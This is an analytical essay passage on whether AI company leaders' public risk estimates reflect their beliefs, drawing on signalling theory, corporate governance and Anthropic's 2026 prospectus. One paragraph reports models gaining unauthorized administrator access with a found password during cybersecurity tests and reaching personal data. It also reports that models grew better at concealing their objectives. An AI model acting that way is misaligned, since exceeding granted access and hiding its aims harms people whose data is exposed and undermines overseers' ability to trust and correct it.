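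The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for computers, but not to train larger models on them. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Amodei could move a good part of that research capacity to safety work and still honor the contracts. The contracts help explain why Anthropic stays open, but not how it divides its computing power between safety and capability.

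A contract also changes what an observer can learn from the conduct that follows it. Take an executive who values success at 1 and catastrophe at −4, compared with stopping at no cost. She should build as long as she puts the risk below 20 percent. Now suppose she signs contracts that would cost her 1 if she stopped. From then on she should build as long as

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 > −1, so *p* < 40%

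If bad test results raise her credence from 15 to 30 percent after she signs, she will carry on, even though she would not have signed at 30 percent. Even an observer who knew her values exactly could infer from her carrying on only that her credence is below 40 percent. The observer could learn more from her signature, which shows that her credence was below 20 percent when she signed.

### How much the person at the top matters

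If constraints decided everything, companies would behave the same whoever ran them. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested this in *Managing with Style* (2003) by following managers from one company to another. They studied about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999 and slightly over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more of them. They first calculated how much of the variation in firms' decisions they could explain using the firm, the year and circumstances such as the firm's size and earnings. Then they added the managers' identities to see how much more they could explain.

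| Decision | Variation explained without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | about 96% |
| Cash holdings | 77% | 80% |
| Debt (leverage) | 39% | 41% |
| Earnings relative to interest payments | 31% | 41% |

These percentages are adjusted R², a measure of fit with a penalty for each added variable. Adding the managers' identities raised it by more than 4 percentage points on average, and by about 11 for the number of acquisitions. The same increase is more substantial when there was less variation left to explain. Managers accounted for over half of the remaining variation in capital spending, but only about a thirtieth of it in debt.

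Individual managers differed considerably. The firms made about 0.7 acquisitions a year on average. A manager at the 25th percentile lowered that number by 0.49, and one at the 75th percentile raised it by 0.44. Managers also took their habits to their next firm. If a manager's first firm had 1 percentage point more debt than expected, the second tended to have about half a point more. When Bertrand and Schoar repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second firm three years earlier, the pattern almost disappeared, so the changes don't seem to have started before the manager arrived.

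Boards don't choose managers at random, so Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have measured what managers cause. A board that already wants to buy other companies may hire a chief executive known for doing so. The firm's conduct would then change when the new chief executive arrived, but it would reflect the board's wishes. Other managers matter too. For acquisitions, executives below the chief executive and the finance chief had a particularly large effect, especially division heads and chief operating officers.

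None of these firms had to decide whether to risk a catastrophe. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) used the same approach and found that managers help to explain a firm's exposure to market-wide movements, but that is still a very different kind of risk. There is some theoretical reason to expect managers to have more influence at an AI company. In Dessein and Santos's model in *Managerial Style and Attention*, small differences in managers' expertise can lead to dramatically different conduct when the environment is complex, because managers direct their limited attention in ways that amplify those differences.

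Bertrand and Schoar's method can't measure how much Amodei or Hassabis affects his company's conduct. They had to leave out managers who never changed firms, because such a manager's effect can't be separated from the firm's. Amodei has been chief executive only of Anthropic, and Hassabis has led DeepMind since he co-founded it. Whatever is distinctive about Anthropic's conduct could come from Amodei, from his co-founders, or from the company they have since built.

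### Who can overrule Amodei and Altman

Investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders on general matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned jointly by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors. The law also gives the directors some freedom because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

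Amodei doesn't control the Class F share alone, however, because he needs three of the other six founders to form a majority. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A serious disagreement about safety among the founders could therefore give control of those votes to investors, who have a great deal to lose from a slowdown. The share also lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

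The Trust could in principle bring in directors who would replace Amodei. Given its purpose, it has little obvious reason to replace him for being too cautious. But Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so it may not push him toward caution either. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Altman's formal position is weaker. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, and Altman received no shares. His freedom depends on the board's confidence and on the loyalty the staff showed in 2023. Hassabis has even less freedom, because Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The explanation that an executive would stop but doesn't control the firm is therefore most plausible for Hassabis and least plausible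 for Anthropic's founders acting together.

### Who leaves and who stays

People who become very worried about a company's work are more likely to leave it, so the ones who remain are not a fair sample of informed opinion. Suppose a hundred people understand a company's technology equally well, and 25 each put the risk of catastrophe at 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. If more of the worried ones quit over a few years, the average estimate among those who remain will be lower than it was for the whole group.

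| Credence | At the start | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 5% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Average credence | 19% | 35% | about 10% |

The average risk estimate among those who stay is about half of what it was for the whole group, although nobody has lied or changed their mind. If the company promotes its next chief executive from among them, she will probably be less worried than equally well-informed colleagues who left. Her estimate may be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what informed people think.

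Not everyone who worries about the danger leaves. Coxon left Anthropic over it, while Hubinger agreed with him and stayed. Herbst reports that Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. Irving gave that figure to Palisade Research, an advocacy group that interviewed 12 current and former employees of the leading companies. People who agree to such an interview are not a representative sample, so an observer who listened only to them would probably overestimate how worried insiders are.

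Departures can also put worried people in charge elsewhere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which they distrusted, so OpenAI lost some of its more worried staff and Anthropic began with worried leaders. People also leave for reasons other than worry about catastrophe. The OpenAI directors who lost their seats in 2023 had clashed with Altman over candor, and their departure doesn't show that they thought catastrophe was more likely than he did.

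Removal matters as much as resignation. Suppose a board would replace any chief executive who came to think catastrophe likely enough to halt the company's work. The company would carry on however many of its chief executives changed their minds, because each one who wanted to stop would soon be replaced by one who didn't. An observer could infer from the company's conduct only that its present chief executive is willing to continue. If Bengio's call for safety-minded employees to leave succeeds, it will have a similar effect on the staff, whatever else it achieves.

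### Constraints of the founders' own making

These pressures don't fully excuse founders who kept voting control, because the founders chose most of them. Anthropic's founders decided which investors to accept, which computing contracts to sign and whether to sell shares to the public. Amodei was already giving his estimates of the risk in 2023, long before the company took on obligations of this size. Someone who expected that she might have to stop one day could have made smaller commitments to suppliers or paid more for the right to cancel.

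Anthropic did get some of that flexibility. KSL reports that Anthropic can cancel most of a deal with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion through 2029, on 90 days' notice. Commercial caution could explain this clause as well as fear of catastrophe could, since a company unsure of its revenue would also want to be able to cancel.

The founders have also shown that they can resist strong pressure. They refused to give the US government unrestricted lawful use of Anthropic's models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could drive other customers away. Refusing one customer is much easier than halting all new research, but this refusal makes it harder to believe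 that the founders simply do whatever brings in money.

A founder could answer that without large investors and long contracts, the company wouldn't have the computing power to be at the frontier. That is true, but the founder is then arguing that being at the frontier is worth the loss of freedom, which is different from arguing that the company is constrained. The founder then needs to show that the company does some good by being there.

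The founders are more responsible for what the company does because they chose its constraints, but its present conduct is no better a guide to what they believe now. If Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe had doubled last month, the contracts would still bind Anthropic as tightly as if someone else had signed them. The founders' most informative choices are those they made while still free to choose otherwise, such as before a large contract or a share sale.

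A chief executive who can't stop her company can still resign, so lack of control can't by itself explain why she stays. She might stay because she expects a less careful successor, thinks she can still influence smaller decisions, or likes the position. An outsider would have to know her goals to tell which.

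## Cheap talk and costly signals

When Amodei tells an interviewer that the risk is 25 percent, he gives up almost nothing, and he would give up no more if he thought the risk was 1 percent. Economists call this kind of statement cheap talk, whether or not it is true. Someone who delays a product or resigns from a well-paid job does give something up. Such an act is a costly signal if it reveals something about the person because a different kind of person would not find it worthwhile.

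### What listeners can learn from cheap talk

A statement can be informative even if the speaker could have said something else just as easily. If a friend in the passenger seat says that the next exit is yours, you believe her because she wants to arrive too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener who want somewhat different things. The speaker effectively divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better on average when their interests are more similar.

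Suppose Nadia runs an AI company and knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every level is equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and Nadia wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed her exact figures, she would understate them, and the regulator would learn to correct for it. But she can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 70 and "high" when it is above. The regulator then sets the strictness at the middle of the range she reports, either 35 or 85. If the danger is 80, Nadia wants a strictness of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it is in her interest to truthfully say "high".

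An executive who wanted the rules only 2 points looser could credibly distinguish five levels of danger, but if she wanted them 25 points looser, nothing she said would be informative.

The direction of her interests also matters. If she wants the rules 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict rules would hurt smaller rivals more, "high" then covers everything above 30 and is much weaker evidence of danger. To judge an executive's warning, a listener therefore needs to know what the executive would gain from being believed, which is hard when investors, recruits, customers and governments all hear the same interview.

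### Why the cost has to differ

Actions can be informative even when interests conflict. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the classic model. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart when hiring. Education costs the less productive workers twice as much, counting effort as well as money. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else, and the degree costs the more productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5. Since the degree raises pay by 1, only the more productive workers get it.

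Employers can then correctly infer who is productive, even though nobody in this example learns anything from education. If the degree cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. Spence adds that workers needn't think of themselves as signaling. Similarly, an executive's sacrifice can be informative even if she isn't trying to prove anything.

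Suppose a firm could delay a new model for extra safety work but would lose 5 in sales by doing so. An executive who believes the model might be dangerous values the added safety at 4, while one who doesn't believe this values it at 0. Either executive would also earn a good reputation by delaying.

| Value of the reputation | Believer's net gain | Disbeliever's net gain | Who delays |
|---|---|---|---|
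| 0 | −1 | −5 | Neither |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | Believer only |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | Both |

The delay distinguishes the two executives only if the reputation is worth between 1 and 5. Neither executive delays if it is worth less, and both do if it is worth more. Strong public admiration for careful companies therefore makes their care weaker evidence of what their leaders believe.

The public might notice that it is rewarding disbelievers. Suppose half of all executives are believers, and the reputation is worth 6 times the share of delaying firms run by believers. If everyone delayed, it would be worth only 3, and disbelievers would stop delaying. In equilibrium, all the believers and a fifth of the disbelievers delay. Believers then run five in six of the delaying firms, so the reputation is worth 5, and disbelievers do equally well whether or not they delay. An observer who sees a delay should raise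 her probability that the executive is a believer from 50 percent to about 83 percent.

### Paying now and promising to pay later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can show resolve. She can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or she can tie her hands with a public commitment, so that her citizens will punish her if she backs down. The firm's delay is a sunk cost. A public promise to pause development if a model fails a safety test is an attempt to tie hands, and it works only if employees, customers or voters would punish the company for breaking it.

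A promise that takes effect only if danger appears is a weak signal of belief, because a disbeliever expects it to cost less than a believer does. Suppose that keeping the promise would cost a firm 20 if its model failed a test. A believer who puts the chance of failure at 25 percent expects the promise to cost 5, while a disbeliever who puts it at 1 percent expects it to cost 0.2. This is the reverse of what Spence's model requires. The believer may still make the promise because she wants the safety, but a disbeliever will make it for even a slight gain in reputation.

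A promise to pause once a model reaches a certain level of skill would be better evidence, provided both executives expect models to reach that level soon. Both would then expect to lose about the same amount by making the promise, but only the believer would value the pause for its own sake.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI and adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due over time, as when a company commits to years of outside checks. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender may recover them later, as with interpretability research. A company whose leaders don't fear a catastrophe might also fund that research to improve its products, so reducible costs are weaker evidence of such fear.

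### Claude's late release and Altman's complaint

*Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's late release of its chatbot Claude as a costly signal. Anthropic held Claude back until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took this as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off at other companies.

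The strength of a signal depends on what the sender expected it to cost. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude looks extremely expensive in hindsight, but its founders may have thought they were giving up little, because before November 2022 hardly anyone, including people at OpenAI, foresaw how popular a chatbot would be. Waiting a few more months after ChatGPT's success is better evidence, unless the product wasn't ready.

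Toner was then a director of OpenAI, and the paper praised a competitor and criticized OpenAI. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her for it. He told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said that Altman had misled other directors to try to push her off the board. The board dismissed Altman within weeks of the paper's publication.

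A think tank paper is normally cheap talk, but a director usually has reasons to speak well of her company, so regulators could reasonably take her criticism more seriously than a rival's. Altman's reaction also suggests he thought a reputation for safety was worth a lot to OpenAI. If he was right, the row in the delay example where the reputation is worth 6 may be closer to reality, and caution at any AI company is weaker evidence of its leaders' beliefs.

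### A price combines belief and concern

Even a delay that only a believer would choose doesn't reveal her credence, just as building AI didn't reveal Ruth's, Omar's or Ines's. She might value the safety gained at 4 because she thinks the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points and treats a catastrophe as a loss of 100, or because she thinks it cuts the risk by 1 point and treats a catastrophe as a loss of 400. Another executive might never think about catastrophe and expect the extra testing to save 4 in lawsuits over ordinary faults.

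All three would delay. Raising the cost of the delay until they refused would show that each values the safety at 4, but not why.

### Warnings as advertising

The claim that AI companies warn about catastrophe to sell AI is strongest when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real but argues that the warnings help the companies anyway, "intentional or not". Companies hoping for trillion-dollar share sales need investors to think they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could wipe out civilization makes it sound that powerful. Customers may also conclude that such a technology can handle routine work like email. One could add that investors might favor founders who talk this way. The industry would then end up with leaders who believe their own warnings but who rose partly because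 those warnings attracted money.

Another version, as Alexander describes it, is that if AI is too dangerous for most companies, governments may let only a few large and politically connected ones build it. The economics are plausible. A licensing system that cost each developer $100 million a year would ruin a startup with annual revenue of $50 million, but it would take well under 1 percent of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic brought in during the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Mowshowitz's figure.

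Alexander replied in October 2026 that all such stories are clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". In the 2024 survey he cites, 72 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. He also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Two of them, Bengio and Hinton, campaign about the danger and don't run a major AI company, while the third, Yann LeCun, runs one worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

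Alexander also quotes a New Yorker story about OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei worked there. Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to executives that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race, and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how it could raise more money. This is only Hedley's recollection, but if it is accurate, Amodei's side was pressing the issue in private, where it couldn't impress customers, and a colleague focused on winning saw no commercial use for it.

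This evidence shows that the companies didn't invent the danger, but Serazio never says they did. His argument, though, can't show that executives disbelieve their warnings. If believers and disbelievers both benefit from warning, both will do it, just as both firms delayed when the reputation was worth 6. Someone who says "it's just marketing" can fairly conclude that the warnings are poor evidence of belief, but needs other evidence that they are insincere.

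Whether a warning helps sell a product also depends on what the warning is about. A company might boast that its product is frighteningly powerful, but not that nobody knows how to control it. Hubinger's post of September 2026, which Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was closer to the second kind of statement. He wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that companies in that position spend money to suppress such headlines. The article also grants that talk of danger has helped Anthropic in other ways, since Coxon joined the company for its reputation for safety.

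Coxon's own account is evidence against the advertising theory. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear. If fear sold the product, they would have reason to play up their fear in the press instead.

Some of the reaction in Washington also fits poorly with the idea that companies warn of catastrophe to win protective rules. Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell", then said that pausing was impossible because China wouldn't pause. A company hoping for protective rules couldn't count on fear to produce them, though one senator's response doesn't show that warnings never do.

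### The risk language in Anthropic's prospectus

If warnings of catastrophe raised share prices, a company would have a strong reason to stress them to investors. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26, 2026 devotes over 90 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes.

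Yet the sentence about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is cautious. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints it in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised", and attributes these concerns to people inside Anthropic and to outside researchers, regulators and others, who worry that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers don't use appropriate safeguards. Anthropic's management could sign this sentence whether it put the risk at 25 percent or 0.1 percent. Mowshowitz observes that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. That would be a strange way to present the risk if it were meant as a selling point.

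Anthropic has a good legal reason to include the sentence whatever its leaders believe. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement leaves out an important fact, and the company can be liable even if the omission was innocent. Warnings also help a company defend its optimistic forecasts in court.

Suppose Anthropic's leaders thought there was a one in a thousand chance of an AI accident that would crash the share price, and that omitting the warning would then add $10 billion to the damages. Omitting it would have an expected cost of $10 million, while including it would take lawyers a few hours. Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, but the warning also covers smaller disasters, so even someone who thought extinction practically impossible would include it.

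The sentence should therefore hardly change an observer's mind. Suppose leaders who put the risk at 25 percent would include such a warning 99 percent of the time, and leaders who put it at 1 percent would include it 95 percent of the time. An observer who initially thought the two kinds of leaders equally likely should raise the probability that these leaders are the worried kind from 50 percent to 51 percent.

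Research on how judges treat these warnings supports the legal explanation. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examines over 500 judicial opinions from 1996 to 2015 in lawsuits about companies' forward-looking statements. When judges found the warnings inadequate, it was most often because the company had left out an important risk. They were less likely to fault long and unspecific warnings. One judge, ruling for Motorola, remarked that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. The study covers companies already listed on a stock exchange, and different rules apply to forecasts in a first share sale, but the incentive to list every risk is similar.

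Listing a risk can hurt a company, though. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a law firm's review, explains that warnings which would fit any company offer too little protection, and that a risk disclosure can itself be a misrepresentation. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) finds that standard language can lose companies money and attract lawsuits. It favors the explanation that companies accept these consequences to obscure sensitive information or to avoid investigating their own risks.

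Before the filing, State of AI predicted that frank language would be costly because plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators could use it against the company. It expected Anthropic to write about regulation, reputation and liability instead. Anthropic named the risk to humanity anyway, which is slight evidence of candor. But Hubinger had published his own estimate less than seven weeks earlier, so leaving it out would have been conspicuous. Investors don't seem to have minded the warning much. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, though nobody can know the price they would have reached without the warning.

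Risk sections generally contain some useful information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues, in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that American companies facing greater risk disclose more risk factors and devote more of the text to the type of risk they face. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that while annual disclosure was voluntary, companies more likely to face shareholder lawsuits wrote more, revised more from year to year and told investors more about future risk than companies less likely to face them. The differences narrowed after regulators made disclosure compulsory in 2005, and the two groups' warnings became about equally informative. The fact that a company discloses risks is a weaker signal when every company has to.

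These studies check warnings against measurable outcomes, such as later swings in share prices. They can't show whether a sentence about extinction reflects anyone's estimate of the risk.

In more specific passages of the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, as Mills reports. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. According to Nolan, the company also said its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behavior, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. These disclosures are better evidence about the danger than about anyone's belief in it, because a chief executive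 who dismissed the risk of extinction would still have had to report the incidents.

Changes in the wording could reveal more than the wording itself. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* finds that companies that updated their risk factors had lower stock returns around the filing date, which suggests that investors learn something from updates. Anthropic must now file quarterly reports. If it replaced "Concerns have been raised" with a statement that management considers a catastrophe likely, standard legal practice would not explain the change.

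### Employees who gave up equity

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in equity. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo didn't know that when he refused. He puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 80 percent.

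His refusal is much better evidence of sincerity than a number given on a stage, because few people who thought the danger was imaginary would risk $2 million for the right to talk about it. It is weaker evidence that he put the risk of extinction at 80 percent. If he thought speaking freely would lower that risk by one in a billion, he would expect it to save eight lives on average, at $250,000 each. A generous person who put the risk at 1 percent could believe that too. He might also have refused because he thought no company should be able to buy a former employee's silence.

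Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Alexander. The political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote in a reply to Coxon's post that Coxon had been at Anthropic only six weeks. If so, much of that equity was probably pay he had yet to earn. But Coxon, who is 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the AI industry altogether, so he also gave up what any competitor would have paid him. He gained an enormous audience by resigning, but he may not have expected it, and only the attention he expected would weaken his resignation as evidence of his beliefs.

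Most worried employees haven't made such a sacrifice, but this doesn't show that they are insincere. In the delay example, even the believer carried on when she had no reputation to gain. An employee may also think, as Halberstadt does, that she can achieve more from the inside.

Coxon's sacrifice supports what he says about his own fear more than what he says about his superiors. He would have given up the same money whether he had heard executives express real alarm or had read too much into a few nervous remarks. His report is still useful because he worked at two of the companies and said publicly what he had heard. But he didn't name the executives or give their estimates, so his report doesn't show whether any particular chief executive believes the figure they give in public.

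## Changing statements: new evidence or new incentives

Altman said in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, and in 2026 he called the chance "very low". He may have learned something reassuring in between, or running OpenAI may have changed what he says, and perhaps what he believes. A change that follows a person's interests rather than new evidence is called incentive drift. One way to look for it is to compare what executives said before and after they had AI companies.

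### Amodei since 2013

On October 27, 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Alexander cites the meeting to show that Amodei worried about superintelligence long before he had anything to sell. But in the summary that MIRI (2014) published with every participant's approval, Amodei usually takes the less worried side.

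Yudkowsky imagined an AI that aimed at smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so covered the universe with them. Amodei found this kind of failure implausible and objected, in the transcript MIRI also published, that such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world". He suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would first get basic facts about the world wrong, and so never become a threat. He did see some dangers, such as an AI whose plans took into account how people would react to its answers. He also thought it was relatively easy to get people to act on safety, which Yudkowsky denied. He took the subject seriously in 2013, but that doesn't mean he would have put the risk at 25 percent.

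Amodei sounded even calmer in 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that AI was "likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity" and that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. But Christiano was also a co-author, and in 2023 he put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 46 percent. A joint paper is poor evidence of what any one of its authors believes. The wording is also compatible with Amodei's later figure, since an outcome with a 75 percent chance is likely.

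That August, in a podcast interview that Conn's *Transcript* (2016) reproduces, Amodei called the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky "quite thought provoking". But he thought researchers should stick for the time being to systems like the ones that existed then. This was advice about how to do research, and we can't infer from it how likely he thought a catastrophe was. A year later, in another podcast interview, which Alexander quotes, he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate.

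Amodei gave his percentages only after he had founded Anthropic. They ran from 10 to 25 percent in 2023, and he said 25 percent in 2025. In a January 2026 essay, according to Axios, he warned that civilization faced "real danger" without quick and intelligent action. But he also cautioned against "doomerism" and said he believed deeply in "our ability to prevail". He wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", a line Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had "become convinced" that companies must slow down.

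So Amodei sounded more worried as his stake in AI grew. If he were simply persuading himself that his product was safe, he should have sounded less worried. The change could be advertising, but it could also be a reasonable response to AI systems that improved enormously over those years.

### Altman since 2015

Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in startups, when he posted *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. His line about "the greatest threat" ranks dangers without giving their probabilities. He wrote that an engineered virus, for example, was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Someone who put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent, and from everything else at less, could have written that line and could also call the risk "very low" today.

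Other things Altman wrote are harder to reconcile with a low estimate. He wrote that it "may not be possible" for humanity to survive superhuman AI. In a second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wrote that the good outcome was "not the default case". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered that post on March 6. In a June interview he made his remark about the end of the world and the "great companies" that would come first. Taken literally, that remark puts the risk above 50 percent. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he said in the same interview that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were president.

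Altman made these statements before OpenAI launched in December 2015, but he may already have been thinking of starting something like it. In the second post, he wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" and to provide plenty of research money for groups that complied. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk, in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The posts are still good evidence that Altman was worried, but a skeptic could reply that expressing worry helped plans he already had.

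In May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the line about the greatest threat and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Further into the hearing he said, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed the joint statement about extinction, and that autumn he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct.

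His 2025 essays were milder. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he expected the transition to superintelligence to be gradual and manageable, with alignment as a problem to solve along the way. But in September 2026, two months after his "very low" statement, he wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that he also wanted companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. Both statements can be sincere, since even a 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which could easily justify some delay.

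### Musk since 2014

Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" (quoted in *Superintelligence FAQ*) in October 2014, over a year before OpenAI was founded and almost nine years before xAI. Like Altman's line, this is a ranking. He also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which passed the money on to researchers working on the risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The gift is better evidence of concern than the remark, but it was less than a thousandth of his wealth, which was over $10 billion at the time.

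In December 2015 Musk became co-chair of OpenAI with Altman and told an interviewer, "we want AI to be widespread". The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* compares this plan to mailing every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon. So people were asking how his conduct fitted his warnings long before he owned an AI company.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In 2024 he put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. In July 2025, after xAI released a new model, Axios quoted him as saying "Most likely it'll be good". This is consistent with his earlier estimate, because someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should also think a good outcome is most likely.

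Founding xAI changed what Musk did far more than what he said about the danger of AI. If his interests biased any of his beliefs, the most likely one is his claim that AI was coming whether or not he took part.

### What honest updating looks like

Suppose Helen puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and is waiting for the result of an important safety test. She thinks there is a one in four chance that the result will be bad, in which case she will raise her estimate to 55 percent. Otherwise she will lower it to 15 percent. The average of her possible future estimates is

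0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%

This average is the same as her estimate today. If it were 20 percent, she would already have reason to say 20. Her estimate will probably fall a little and may rise a lot, but she can't expect it to move in either direction on average. If both outsiders and the founders themselves could reliably predict that founders' estimates would drop after they raised money, that would be good evidence of incentive drift.

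Extinction complicates this. Suppose Helen thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction in each of the next ten years, or about 18 percent in total. If five years pass safely, the risk over the remaining five is about 10 percent. Her estimate will fall steadily for as long as she is alive to report it. The large rise that would balance the fall occurs only if humanity dies out, when nobody could record it. A gradual decline in an estimate with a fixed end date is therefore not a sign of bias.

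Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test of rational updating that doesn't require knowing what evidence the person saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero when the person is sure. If the person updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

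In one of their examples, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin. Her credence that both will land heads starts at 25 percent.

| Tosses | Chance | Her credence | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 1/2 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | | 0.1875 |

Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, to zero, which matches the average movement. If someone keeps making large changes to her estimate without becoming any surer, she is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. Someone who becomes very sure with hardly any movement is probably giving new evidence too little weight.

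Now suppose an executive says 10 percent, then 25, then 10 again. Her movement is 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at both the beginning and the end, so it has not fallen.

### Why a short series can't convict anyone

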